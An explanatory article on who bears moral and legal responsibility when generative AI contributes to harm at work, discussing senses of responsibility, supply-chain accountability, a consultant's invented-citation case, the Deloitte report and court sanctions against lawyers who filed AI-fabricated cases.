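# Who Is Responsible When Generative AI Is Part of Everyday Work

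## What responsibility means and who is involved

Generative AI is software that produces text, code, images or other content in response to a request. The kind most people encounter at work runs on a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. People use it to draft reports, summarise documents, reply to customers and, increasingly, to carry out whole tasks on a computer. When the result harms someone, several parties have contributed to it: the company that trained the model, the firm that built a product on it, the organisation that put the product to use, and the person who typed the request and passed on the answer. Philosophers, lawyers and managers disagree about which of them should answer for the harm, partly because they mean different things by "responsible".

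In August 2026, 40.5% of employed respondents in the United States used generative AI for their jobs, according to Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker*, which is based on a nationally representative survey of adults aged 18 to 64. The figure varies between survey waves; *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI* (Nordqvist, 2026) reported 45.2% for May from the same tracker. Generative AI took up only 5.3% of working hours in August. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) found that workers use it in many occupations, but that in most of them fewer than half do. A manager who receives a draft can therefore rarely assume either that a colleague used AI or that they did not.

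### The senses of the word

The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart told a story about a reckless ship's captain that used "responsible" to describe the captain's duties, the cause of the shipwreck and the captain's legal liability for it. In *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023) adapt Hart's list of these senses to AI systems. With small changes, their scheme gives five senses of "responsible" that are worth distinguishing.

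**Causal responsibility** is the least demanding kind. A toddler who pulls on a tablecloth is causally responsible for the broken plates, but no sensible person blames the toddler. Porter and colleagues count something as a cause if it is a necessary element in a set of conditions that together suffice for the outcome. By that test, the parent who laid the table within reach is also a cause. In a long chain of companies and employees, nearly everyone will meet the test, so it helps little in deciding who is to blame.

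A person has **backward-looking responsibility** for something that has already happened when others can properly blame them, praise them or demand an explanation for it. A friend who promises to feed your cat and then forgets is responsible in this sense for the cat going hungry. On Porter and colleagues' account, the friend can be blamed only if the outcome was their own doing and they fell short of a duty or of the care people owe one another.

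**Forward-looking responsibility** is the task of making sure something goes well. A lifeguard has it from the start of the shift, whether or not a swimmer gets into trouble. According to Porter and colleagues, a task of this kind that an organisation assigns should be clear, suited to its context, achievable with the person's abilities and support, and free of conflict with their other duties. Taking over from an automated car in an instant, for example, is not an achievable task for a driver. Failing at a task nobody could have done is a poor reason to blame someone, so how an organisation assigns tasks affects whom it can fairly blame afterwards.

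**Answerability** means being the person others can properly ask to explain and justify an outcome. If a school coach trip returns three hours late, the head teacher owes the parents an explanation, even if a closed motorway caused the whole delay. A person can therefore be answerable in this everyday sense without deserving blame. Philosophers also use the term more technically. David Shoemaker, for example, ties it to the value judgements behind a person's conduct.

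**Liability** is the legal duty to pay for or repair a harm, and it too can exist without moral blame. Under vicarious liability, for example, a bakery may have to pay for a garden wall its driver knocked down on a delivery, even if the owner chose the driver carefully. More often, a claimant has to prove negligence. In common law countries, this means showing that the other side owed them a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused a harm of the kind the duty covers. People can also claim compensation under a contract, but with few exceptions only if they signed it.

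### Control and knowledge

Most philosophers hold that a person is to blame for something only if it was sufficiently in their control (the control condition) and they knew or should have known about it (the knowledge condition). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) sets out both conditions.

Both go back to Aristotle's discussion of voluntary action in *Nicomachean Ethics*, written in the fourth century BC. Aristotle observed that people pardon what someone does under compulsion or through ignorance, but he defined both excuses narrowly. A man carried off by the wind contributes nothing and is not to blame. A ship's crew who throw the cargo overboard in a storm would never choose to do so for its own sake, but they do choose it, and Aristotle counted the act as closer to voluntary. An employee who skips a check because of a deadline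 is more like the crew than the man in the wind. Ignorance excuses when it concerns the particular circumstances, as when someone means only to show how a catapult works and fires it by accident. Ignorance that comes from carelessness is no excuse, and Aristotle wrote that lawmakers punish people for it "since they have the power of taking care".

Present-day philosophers have refined both conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* summarises the most influential account of control, by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. They argue that a person can be responsible for an action even if they could not have acted differently, but the action must come from a process that is the person's own and that responds to reasons. Someone under hypnosis fails this test because they would have done the same whatever the reasons against it.

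In the standard puzzle about knowledge and responsibility, John is at a gym and presses a button that he thinks is a light switch. It starts a treadmill that Mary is standing on, and she breaks an arm. John seems to have an excuse, unless his ignorance is his own fault, for example because he threw away the instruction booklet or walked past a warning sign. Most philosophers think such culpable ignorance excuses him only partly or not at all.

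One dispute about the puzzle that also applies to AI is how specific the foresight must be. Some philosophers require that John foresaw the kind of harm that occurred, while others think it is enough that he could see someone might get hurt. A company that trains language models knows that they sometimes invent facts, but it cannot know which facts or who will rely on them, so it has a much better excuse under the first view than under the second.

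The other dispute is about whether the person must have the knowledge in mind at the time. An employee might have read many warnings about made-up references but not think of them on a busy afternoon. On the strict view, which Michael Zimmerman and others defend, this employee acted in ignorance and is to blame only if the ignorance results from an earlier wrong done knowingly. Such knowing wrongs are rare, so the strict view would remove much ordinary blame. Its critics reply that people could then avoid blame just by not thinking about what they do. That seems a good reason to reject the strict view, at least for work where checking is part of the job.

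Not everyone accepts the two conditions. Attributionists would hold people to account for conduct that reveals their values even when they lacked control. But in debates about AI, most people assume both conditions, including when they discuss the responsibility gap, a case in which blame seems called for but no one meets the conditions for it.

### The parties in the chain

A typical piece of AI-assisted work passes through the hands of four parties before it reaches a fifth, who has to live with it.

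| Party | What it decides | What it can know |
|---|---|---|
| Developer: trains the underlying model (EU law calls it the model's provider) | Training data, the model's default behaviour, which tests to run, when to release | How often the model makes errors in tests, but not the particular task or its stakes |
| Software vendor: builds a product on the model | Which model to use, whether the product looks up references, what warnings appear on screen | How the product performs on the work it is sold for, but seldom what customers do with the results |
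| Deployer: the organisation that puts the system to use in its work or offers it to customers | Which tasks staff may use it for, their training, the time for checking, who signs off | Its own deadlines, skills and clients, but little about the inside of the model |
| User: prompts the system and relies on, edits or passes on the output | What to ask, what to keep, what to verify | The subject and the purpose, and whether a source exists if they look it up |
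| Affected person: bears the consequences | Almost nothing, beyond whether to complain or appeal | The decision itself, and often not that AI played any part |

Control and knowledge are divided along this chain. The developer has the most influence over how prone the model is to invent things, but knows the least about who a given invention will harm. The user can catch a particular error but cannot change the model's tendency to make such errors. Deployers are in between, and many seem to leave the matter to their staff. Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that, in a survey of US employees for August 2026, 49% said their organisation had integrated AI of some kind, but only 26% said it had communicated a clear plan for doing so.

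The table does not include the AI system itself. Porter and colleagues accept that a system can be a cause and can have tasks, but deny that it can bear moral or legal responsibility. They note that no legal system treats AI systems as legal persons, and in their view such systems are not moral agents because they cannot choose not to act as they do. By contrast, the law recognises companies and public bodies as persons that can owe duties and pay damages. Most philosophers accept that these organisations can be morally responsible too, though Porter and colleagues think this ultimately reduces to the agency of the people inside them.

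### What generative AI changes

Organisations were using software to help make decisions about people long before chatbots. A bank's credit-scoring model takes a fixed set of facts about an applicant and returns a number. The bank can test the model against old loans, set rules for how the number is used, and train the few employees who see it. Machine learning had already made this kind of control harder, as Porter and colleagues note, because a system that meets its goals without explicit instructions is less predictable. Generative AI makes it much harder still.

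The same generative AI product can draft a birthday speech or a review of the evidence on welfare policy, so neither its developer nor its vendor can test every use that customers will think of. Its output also varies, because a language model assigns probabilities to possible next words and the software usually picks among them partly at random. The same request can produce a sound reference one day and an invented one the next, and an investigator who repeats it a month later may never see the error. The text is fluent whether or not it is true, and an invented citation has authors, a plausible title and a year, just as a real one does. Careful-looking prose is therefore a much less reliable sign than it used to be that someone was careful.

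Generative AI also has a wider range of users. Credit-scoring software had trained operators, whereas anyone with a browser can use a chatbot for an ordinary task, with or without telling a manager. Lastly, some systems now act as well as write. A language model with access to tools or online services becomes what Porter and colleagues call an agentic system, which can pursue complex goals over long periods on its own. A person who reads a draft email before sending it has a chance to stop a mistake, but that chance is gone if an agent has already sent the email. These changes are the background to the philosopher Michael Klenk's claim that generative AI both redistributes responsibility and obscures it.

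### A running case

An invented case can help compare the views about where responsibility lies. A consultant uses an AI tool to draft a policy report for a government department. A software vendor built the tool on a developer's model. The draft cites a study that does not exist. The consultant leaves the citation in, and a manager at the consulting firm signs the report. The department relies on the report and cuts a service, and a claimant who depended on that service loses money.

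The consultant is the user, the consulting firm is the deployer, and the manager is the firm's reviewer. The department never prompted the tool, but it made the decision that caused the harm. Any of several unknown facts could change who deserves blame: whether the tool displayed a warning about false references, how long the manager had to read the report, and how much weight the department gave to that one study.

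Most of the running case has happened in real life, except that the running case adds a person who loses money. In July 2025 an Australian government department, DEWR, published a 237-page report by the consulting firm Deloitte on the system that enforces the obligations of people on welfare. *Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report* (Paoli, 2025) describes how the errors were found. Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at Sydney University, saw a book credited to a professor there, on a subject outside the professor's field. He knew at once that something was wrong because he had never heard of the book. Nothing on the page would have alerted a reader without that knowledge. The report also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte issued a corrected version that disclosed the use of generative AI, agreed to a partial refund, and maintained that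 the corrections did not affect the findings. The department's web page for the report, *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (DEWR, 2025), records a further round of corrections in February 2026.

Other cases like it emerged in 2026. In June, the accounting firm KPMG withdrew a report on AI agents after several organisations said it made untrue claims about them (Constantin, 2026, *KPMG pulled its AI report*). In July, the Irish Times reported that PwC, another large firm, had published reports containing AI hallucinations, which are content that an AI system makes up (*PwC published ‘thought leadership’ reports marred by AI hallucinations*, 2026). In November, Accenture was accused of publishing as many as 15 fictitious citations and case studies (Cawley, 2026, *Accenture accused of publishing major research full of AI hallucinations*).

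The Australian case also shows that roles in the chain can overlap. *Deloitte to refund government, admits using AI in $440k report* (Tadros and Karp, 2025) reported that the AI tool ran on an OpenAI model and that the department itself had licensed and hosted the tool, so the client was partly a deployer too. Deloitte also accepted responsibility in some senses but not others. In a letter of apology to the department, Deloitte (2025) took responsibility for the fact that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed", thereby admitting backward-looking responsibility for neglecting a forward-looking task. The refund resolved the matter with the client, but the firm had already limited its liability to everyone else. In a companion document, DEWR's *Statement of Assurance Final Report* (2025), Deloitte accepted "no duty of care to any other person or entity". If the consulting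 firm in the running case used similar wording, the department could ask for its money back, but the claimant, who signed no contract with anyone in the chain, would first have to persuade a court that somebody owed them a duty.

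## How generative AI hides who is responsible

The claimant in the running case probably does not know that the department relied on a consultant's report, let alone that an AI tool invented one of the report's citations. Someone in the chain may well be to blame, but the claimant may never find out who, and this problem comes before any question of law. It is a more ordinary problem than a responsibility gap, because a responsible party exists but other people cannot easily find them.

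### Output that seems to have an author

Part of the difficulty comes from how AI output feels to the reader. Klenk (2025), in *The Ethics of Generative AI*, uses the idea of an affordance, a feature of an object that makes a certain response natural. A chair affords sitting because of its shape and because of human bodies and habits. Generative AI makes it natural for users to experience its output as if an agent had produced it, even without believing that the software is conscious. Klenk calls this "experience-as-real". People tend to treat coherent, responsive behaviour as intentional, and a chat window, a voice or an apparent memory of earlier conversations strengthens the tendency. Software that only sorts or scores things does not have this effect.

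As a result, users may treat the system as a collaborator and defer to its "judgements", even if they know that it understands nothing. Suppose a junior colleague had drafted the consultant's report. The consultant might reasonably have trusted the colleague's citations, and if one turned out to be false, the manager could have asked the colleague where it came from. The AI tool does the colleague's work but cannot take on the colleague's share of the responsibility. The consultant chose to leave in an unchecked citation, but that choice can easily feel like accepting someone else's decision. Klenk argues for this effect but does not measure how often users defer. Experiments on labelling AI an "employee" address that question more directly.

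Klenk also thinks generative AI could make responsibility clearer, because developers can design systems to disclose the assumptions, constraints and value judgements behind an answer. If the consultant's tool had marked the citation "not looked up", the consultant would have had little excuse for passing it on. But if the language model writes the disclosure, it may be as fluent and false as the citation. A label that ordinary software attaches after searching a library catalogue is much more trustworthy.

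### Many hands

Long before AI, it was hard to find one person responsible for work done by many. Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, called this the problem of many hands. So many officials contribute to a government decision, in so many ways, that it is difficult to hold any of them responsible. Thompson thought that the usual answers, which rely on hierarchy or collective responsibility, distort the idea of responsibility. In *Designing Responsibility*, Thompson (2017) later argued that people who blame only the organisation treat all its members as equally guilty or excuse them all, however much each contributed.

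A long and careful record can still leave out who was responsible. The commission that investigated the attacks of 11 September 2001, one of Thompson's examples, interviewed hundreds of people and published a 567-page report, but it declined to judge the individuals who had made the key decisions. One of its co-chairs later said that a list of bad actors would have "blown the commission apart".

Thompson would instead ask whether each person's action or omission helped cause the outcome, and whether they acted in ignorance or under compulsion. Many common excuses look weak under this test, including "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have." This is often true in an organisation, where people are replaceable, but if it excuses one person, it excuses each of the others in turn, and no one is responsible. Thompson therefore counts an action as a cause if the outcome would not have happened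 without it, assuming no one else would have done the same. The consultant cannot escape blame by pointing out that any colleague would also have left the citation in.

Ignorance is often a poor excuse too. An executive who did not foresee which employee would skip which step is still responsible if mistakes of that kind were likely, for example because staff had strong incentives to finish quickly. The same is largely true of a consulting firm that combines tight deadlines with a tool known to invent references.

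Thompson also recommends describing the outcome precisely. It may be impossible to name one person who caused the environmental damage from an oil spill, but much easier to find out who failed to take the usual precautions when drilling the well. In the running case, "no one opened the cited study before the manager signed" has far fewer causes than "a claimant lost money". The method has limits because, as Thompson accepts, the harm a large organisation does often exceeds everything for which its members are individually to blame.

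Generative AI increases the number of people who contribute to a piece of work. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) describes how different groups define a machine learning system's task, choose its data, train many versions, select one and monitor it in use. Companies that build on another firm's model also inherit the work of everyone who contributed to that model. The invented citation could therefore partly result from the developer's training, the vendor's instructions to the model and the consultant's request. The paper nevertheless calls tracing such harms "an addressable technical challenge, not an insurmountable epistemological barrier". That seems right when the companies keep good records but much too hopeful otherwise.

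### Bugs, scapegoats and disclaimers

In 1996, Helen Nissenbaum, one of Cooper's co-authors, described four barriers to accountability in computing. In her view, people are to blame for a harm if they caused it through their own fault, and they are accountable when they step forward to answer for it. One barrier, the problem of many hands, hides who caused the harm. The other three are treating errors as inevitable bugs, blaming the computer, and claiming ownership without liability.

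**Bugs** hide fault because large programs nearly always contain errors, which tempts people to treat any particular error as a natural hazard. As debugging tools improve, an error that programmers once accepted as inevitable can become a sign of careless work. Machine learning has made it easier to call errors inevitable, because some really are part of how a statistical system works.

Cooper and colleagues give the example of a system that detects skin cancer with an expected accuracy of 94%. If it performs as promised, its developers can say that a missed tumour was one of the expected errors, and if it does worse, they can call the shortfall a bug. Either way, they can explain the failure without mentioning the people who decided that 94% was good enough.

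A vendor can similarly point out that all language models sometimes invent references, but those references don't have to reach a client. Someone can look up whether a study exists, so a false citation in a finished report means that nobody checked or that somebody ignored the result. Expectations about "inevitable" errors can also change. Computer scientists traced much of the unfair discrimination in machine learning to skewed training data and developed methods to reduce it, when they could have accepted it as a property of the technology.

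**Blaming the computer** hides the people involved. Nissenbaum compared it to blaming the bullet for a shooting, because the bullet is a cause but has no intentions. People are especially tempted to blame a computer when it does work for which a person used to be responsible. The data scientist Rumman Chowdhury coined the term "moral outsourcing" for the broader tendency to shift responsibility for ethical decisions from the people who make or use technology to the technology itself. Saying "The AI made up the source" may be accurate about the cause, but it doesn't identify anyone who could answer for the report.

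A human can also be the scapegoat. Cooper and colleagues describe manufacturers who accuse users of misusing a product to distract from its unclear or misleading design, citing accidents involving Tesla's "Autopilot" driving feature. A software vendor could likewise advertise a tool for researching reports and then blame the consultant for trusting its references.

Masley argues in *It's much easier to hold computers accountable* that people can easily identify problems with a large company's software and pressure the company into changing it. OpenAI can be condemned whenever ChatGPT contributes to another user's mental breakdown, whereas people who have a similar effect on others online often stay anonymous. This argument works well for failures that many people can see and connect to a product, but less well for a single false citation in a report whose readers do not know that its author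 used AI.

**Ownership without liability** is different because everyone may know who the owner is. Nissenbaum observed that software companies were strengthening their property rights while using licence terms to avoid liability. Cooper and colleagues add that some companies refuse independent audits of their systems by claiming trade secrecy, so a company can own the evidence of its own fault. Deloitte similarly refused to accept a duty of care to anyone except its client, though for a report rather than software. For a range of harms with many contributors, Cooper and colleagues favour strict liability, which requires compensation without proof of fault, so that victims don't bear the loss just because they can't prove who was at fault.

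### Agency laundering

People sometimes blame a computer out of confusion, but *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies*, by Rubel, Castro and Pham, describes something worse. People launder their agency when they use a technology or process to do something, and then let its involvement keep others from demanding an explanation if the results are bad. The paper applies the idea to cases including Facebook's automated advertising suggestions, algorithmic evaluations of schoolteachers and risk assessments in criminal sentencing. For example, a school district could dismiss a teacher over a low score and answer every question about the dismissal by pointing to the score, even though the district chose the scoring system and decided to act on the result.

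Suppose a partner at the consulting firm halves the time allowed for each report because staff now have an AI tool. When the false citation is discovered, the partner tells the department that the AI "hallucinated". This is true, but it draws attention away from the deadline. If the partner had also explained the deadline, there would have been no laundering, even though the firm used the same tool in the same way.

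From outside, it can be hard to tell laundering from an honest but incomplete explanation. So the department should ask who set the deadline and whether anyone had warned the partner about it before making the accusation.

### Responsibility lost between companies

Responsibility can also get lost without anyone trying to hide it. For *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, Widder and Nafus (2022) interviewed 27 AI engineers from companies, universities and open source projects, which publish their code for others to use. The study focuses on modularity, the practice of building software from self-contained parts. Programmers can use a part without knowing how it works, which makes it much easier to build large systems. But modularity also makes it easy for them to see everything outside their own part as somebody else's job. The engineers consistently acknowledged that AI could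 do harm, but they nearly always thought someone else in the supply chain should deal with it.

Their reasons depended on where they worked in the chain. One engineer, who built general-purpose tools, compared the work to building pipe-making equipment that a customer then uses to make gun barrels. Another had assembled a translation demo from existing components. He did not take full responsibility for the components, expected the next engineer to know about bias, and thought the final responsibility lay with the client that deployed the service. Working closer to the customer did not necessarily make people feel more responsible. A technical lead who built virtual reality products for defence clients was glad to have program managers as a buffer between engineers and users, and said of conversations with customers, "I'm not involved, because frankly, I shouldn't be."

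Widder and Nafus thought the translation engineer was stating what he believed were facts, not trying to excuse himself. That makes the problem harder to solve, because a harm can go unaddressed even when everyone in the chain is sincere.

Some of the engineers did act on their concerns. One team removed parts of its software that would have made it too easy to turn a face detection system into one that identifies people. Another engineer watched videos of garment workers whose movements a client wanted to track, and saw that they worked from six in the morning until nine at night. Her team gave the project a low priority until the client went away. These engineers only partly controlled how others used AI, but that was enough to make some harms less likely.

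The interviews took place before the release of ChatGPT, and the study is too small to show how common these attitudes are. But the structure it describes still exists, and *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) draws on the study to explain how responsibility spreads out among the makers of AI components. Knowledge also gets lost along the chain. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives three reasons why an organisation that uses AI may not know about risks its suppliers have created: the suppliers may withhold the information, probably for commercial reasons; they may be unaware of the risks; or a risk may arise only when different components work together.

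For example, the vendor in the running case might instruct the model to support every claim with a reference. The model might rarely invent references without that instruction, and the instruction might be harmless for a model connected to a library catalogue. Together, the model and the instruction produce false citations, but each company can truthfully say that its own part passed its tests. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) observes that companies in the chain keep few robust records, so it is difficult to find the point of failure and each company can plausibly blame another.

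Widder and Nafus suggest letting each company in the chain add what it learns to a model card, a document that describes a model's uses and limitations. The vendor could then record that its instruction led to more invented references. This would work only if people took the document seriously, and in the workplaces Widder and Nafus studied, teams commonly left such tasks to contractors.

### Wording that leaves people out

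Widder and Nafus noticed that engineers often used the passive voice for decisions they could have made differently. One said that "the data input was taken from official available sources", which does not reveal who took it. In *Who Acts, Who Knows, Who Answers?*, Poudyal (2026) looked for similar habits in 366 titles and abstracts of research on generative AI in higher education, published between November 2022 and 14 August 2026 and totalling 91,405 tokens (roughly, words). Poudyal counted how often the texts named different actors and whom they placed under an obligation, as in "Educators should redesign assessment".

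| Actor | Times named | Obligations |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems | 2,050 | 12, on how people should use, describe or restrict them |
| Students | 1,385 | 6 |
| Institutions | 545 | 37 |
| Educators | 389 | 20 |
| Providers and developers | 25 | 2 |
| No one specified | – | 33 |

Of the 166 obligations, 30 fell on abstractions such as "policy" or "curriculum", which stand in for institutions or educators. Most of the rest fell on researchers.

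Providers were by far the least visible actors, although they shape the training data, the interface and the privacy conditions. Poudyal notes that their decisions tend to appear as characteristics of "AI". The texts linked AI to 352 verbs of action but never to a verb of responsibility. "Responsible AI" and "responsible GenAI" appeared 83 times and "responsible use" 66 times, usually with no indication of who was accountable for what. Poudyal's clearest example is "responsibly using GenAI", which assigns duties to users and leaves out the choices that providers and institutions make. Similarly, a consulting firm that tells its consultants to "use AI responsibly" asks them to be careful without saying who chose the tool or who must allow time for checking.

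The evidence that abstracts rarely mention providers is stronger than the evidence that such wording burdens users. Abstracts that stated an obligation directly usually placed it on institutions or educators, and only six obligations fell on students. The concern about users rests more on how Poudyal interprets particular phrases. Education researchers also, unsurprisingly, write more about students than about software companies. The counts rely on approximate rules, and an article may identify people whom its abstract leaves out.

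Poudyal recommends that a statement about responsibility specify who must do what, which claim or decision it concerns, what standard applies, who is owed a justification, and what happens if the person fails. For the consulting firm, "verify AI outputs" could become: "Before the manager signs a report, the consultant must open every cited source and confirm to the manager that it supports the claim. If the consultant cannot do so, the firm will delay the report." If the report still contained a false citation, the department would know whom to ask first.

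### A test for finding the responsible party

When an explanation of a harm leaves out the people involved, it helps to ask **which missing fact, record or role assignment would show who is responsible**. The table applies this question to five explanations someone might give in the running case.

| Explanation | What to ask for | Whom it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| "The AI made up the source." | The tool's activity log and the warnings it displayed | The vendor, if there was no warning; the consultant, if there was a clear one |
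| "Several people worked on the draft." | The document's version history | Whoever added the citation, and anyone who later noticed a problem and left it in |
| "All language models make mistakes." | Test results and the vendor's advertising | The developer or vendor, if it concealed a known weakness |
| "We reviewed the report." | The name of the person assigned to check sources, and the time they had | The manager, or whoever gave the manager too little time |
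| "We relied on expert advice." | The department's record of its decision | The officials who relied on the study, if they ignored reasons to doubt it |

These answers can show that more than one party is responsible. For example, the consultant may have ignored a warning, and the manager may have had only ten minutes to review 200 pages. Both would then bear some responsibility.

The test also shows what is missing from Deloitte's apology to the Australian government department. Deloitte accepted responsibility as a firm but did not say who failed to follow the review processes or whether anyone had enough time to do so. A role assignment and a timesheet would help answer those questions.

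Sometimes a role was never assigned. If nobody at the consulting firm had the task of checking sources, the next question is who had the authority to assign it. Thompson recommends naming people in advance to oversee how an organisation works and correct its weaknesses. They should know the organisation well and be independent enough to criticise it. If they neglect this task, others will know whom to blame, even when many people contributed to the harm. Thompson admits that, ironically, this solution to the problem of many hands adds more hands. *What's my role?* (2024) proposes a related approach for safety-critical AI, in which organisations map out who is responsible for which tasks while they develop a system.

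The claimant can ask these questions but has little power to get answers. The vendor holds the activity log, the firm the version history, and the department the record of its decision. Cooper and colleagues draw on the political scientist Mark Bovens, who argues that accountability requires a forum, meaning a person or body to which someone must explain and justify their conduct. For the claimant, that forum might be a court, a public auditor or a parliamentary committee, and it would need the power to demand the records before anyone deleted them.

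## The case for holding the user responsible

Courts have now dealt with material made up by AI in more than 2,000 cases, and they have mostly asked the person who filed the document to explain it. Journals and universities treat authors and students the same way. The University of Calgary's *AI Is not an Author. You Are* (2025) says, "AI does not take responsibility. You do."

### The argument

For the consultant in the running case, the argument goes like this:

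1. The consultant chose to use the AI tool and chose to leave the citation in.
2. The consultant was the last person who knew that the tool had written the citation and could easily have looked it up.
3. The consultant handed in the draft as their own work, and so vouched for it.
4. People who give professional advice already had a duty not to pass on unchecked work.
5. The consultant is therefore fully to blame for the false citation.

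The first two steps are about control and knowledge. The consultant had control because they could have deleted the citation at any time. Choosing a tool is not enough for blame. A passenger who picks a taxi is not to blame when the driver runs a red light, because the passenger can't brake. On all but the strictest views of the knowledge condition, it is enough that the consultant should have known that such tools invent sources, even if they didn't know that this particular citation was false.

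The third step is that the person whose name is on the work must answer for it, because readers cannot check everything and rely on that person. If people could sign a report and later disown the parts a machine wrote, a signature would give readers little assurance.

The fourth step is that the duty to check is older than AI, and people accept it when they join a profession. This answers the worry that AI is too new for anyone to know what to expect of its users. Consultants have no licensing body like those for lawyers and doctors, so for them this step depends on the contract and the firm's procedures.

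A user can be fully to blame without being the only one to blame. If two people each forget to lock the same door, neither is less at fault because the other also forgot. The argument is therefore compatible with blaming the vendor or the consulting firm as well, and anyone who wants to blame only the user needs a further argument.

### Lawyers who filed invented cases

The best-known example is *Mata v. Avianca*, which a federal judge in New York decided in June 2023. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database of court decisions, reports that two lawyers used ChatGPT to research a personal injury claim against an airline because their firm's research subscription gave them little access to federal cases. They cited at least six decisions that did not exist. When the other side and the judge questioned the cases, the lawyers stood by them and submitted what they said were copies,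 which ChatGPT had also made up.

Judge P. Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 jointly. He also ordered them to write to their client and to every judge whose name appeared on a fabricated opinion. In the *Opinion and Order on Sanctions*, Castel found nothing "inherently improper" in using a reliable AI tool, but held that existing rules give lawyers "a gatekeeping role" over the accuracy of what they file, and he based the sanctions on those rules.

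The American Bar Association, a professional body for US lawyers, took a similar view in its Formal Opinion 512 of July 2024. According to the opinion, as quoted by the legal software company Vaquill, a lawyer who relies on a tool's output without an appropriate degree of independent checking "could violate the duty to provide competent representation". How much checking is appropriate depends on the tool and the task. The law firm Joseph Hollander explains that a lawyer may need to check less if their experience with a tool gives them good reason to rely on it, for example because they have compared its summaries with the original documents and found them accurate. The duty is to take reasonable care, not to guarantee the result, so in principle a careful lawyer could pass on an AI error without being at fault.

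That defence is hard to make when a cited case does not exist, because anyone can look it up. In *United States v. Farris*, a federal appeals court held in April 2026 that lawyers' duties of competence and candour "apply no matter the tools attorneys use", as the think tank AEI reports. The Nebraska Supreme Court went a little further on 4 December 2026 in *State v. Smith*, where the lawyer's duty did not depend on whether AI was used at all. The lawyer had cited two fictitious cases in a criminal appeal, could not explain where they came from, and denied using generative AI to write that part of the brief. Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (2026) reports that the court referred the lawyer to its disciplinary counsel without establishing whether AI was involved.

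Judges have also become less willing to excuse users who did not know the risks. "Ignorance of the risks of AI usage is no longer an excuse," one wrote in a ruling quoted in AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026). The judge fined the lawyer $1,000 and ordered him to take a three-hour course. In 2023 a lawyer might have pleaded honest ignorance of what chatbots do. After three years of publicity, that ignorance looks more like the careless kind that Aristotle thought lawmakers were right to punish.

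Many of the penalties are partly for dishonesty. Castel found that the *Mata* lawyers had acted in bad faith after he and their opponents raised the problem. In February 2026 the Fifth Circuit (2026), another federal appeals court, ordered a lawyer to pay $2,500 for failing to verify a brief that AI had largely drafted and for not being forthcoming about it. She first denied using AI, then said she had used it only to tidy her prose. Legal Newsline reports that she might have avoided the sanction by telling the truth. In New York, a judge ended a case because of a lawyer's false AI citations and later ordered him to pay nearly $39,000 to the opposing lawyers who had uncovered them. He had given them the "runaround" when they tried to collect, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*. Because these sanctions also punish dishonesty that no vendor caused,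 their size is a poor guide to how much blame a user deserves for the original mistake.

In two other rulings, judges distinguished between people who worked on the same document or in the same firm. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* describes a Delaware case in which a judge found that three lawyers had broken the rules of professional conduct but imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two of them. The third had received the brief at the last minute and took responsibility for its errors anyway. Either fact could explain the leniency, but only the late receipt concerns how much control he had. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* discusses a ruling against a lawyer whose firm had adopted rules on AI and trained over 200 staff. The judge did not penalize the firm but ordered the lawyer to pay $2,500 himself. He had chaired the firm's AI subcommittee,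 so he could not credibly claim that he hadn't been warned.

### How common the problem is

By 23 November 2026, Charlotin's database contained 2,334 cases (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). With some exceptions, Charlotin includes a case only if the court found or implied that someone had relied on material that AI made up. In Britain, the barrister Matthew Lee had counted 100 suspected and confirmed cases by October (Lee, 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*).

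Charlotin's count of cases fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 in the fourth quarter up to late November. He attributes the decline mostly to better models and tools. If he is right, the companies that make the tools had a good deal of control over how often this harm occurred. That does not excuse a lawyer who skipped a check, but it is a reason not to hold the user solely responsible.

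The fall may also make AI-assisted work look more reliable than it is. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes research on AI-written briefs in which even the strongest models sometimes conceded points unnecessarily or relied on decisions that another court had set aside. AI can also cite a real case for a claim the case does not support. A free online tool will show whether a case exists, but somebody has to read the case to find out whether it supports the argument.

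Most of the people in the database were representing themselves in court. Hicks puts the number of cases involving licensed lawyers at more than 800. Step four of the argument hardly applies to someone who has no profession and cannot afford a lawyer. Courts have treated such people inconsistently. In 2023 a court in Maine dismissed the complaint of a self-represented litigant who had used AI, and ordered the litigant to pay costs. A few weeks earlier, an Australian court had dismissed a self-represented man's appeal, which cited fictitious authorities, but imposed no penalty because he had no lawyer. The Australian approach seems fairer because, although both litigants signed what they filed, a person without legal training is much less able to recognise a bad citation.

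### Who can be an author

Scientific journals have made the same idea a rule about authorship. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) requires an author to contribute to the research, draft the paper, approve the final version, and be accountable for its accuracy and integrity. A language model can arguably do the first two, but it cannot approve a paper in the sense the editors intend or be accountable for one. In January 2026, the ICMJE (2026) added a section on AI to its recommendations, with separate parts for authors, reviewers and editors.

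The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journals, states that AI tools cannot be authors because "they cannot take responsibility for the submitted work". It adds that they cannot declare conflicts of interest or manage copyright. In the same statement, as quoted by the Oklahoma State University Library, COPE holds human authors fully responsible for their manuscripts, including any parts an AI tool produced. Authors must also disclose which tool they used and how.

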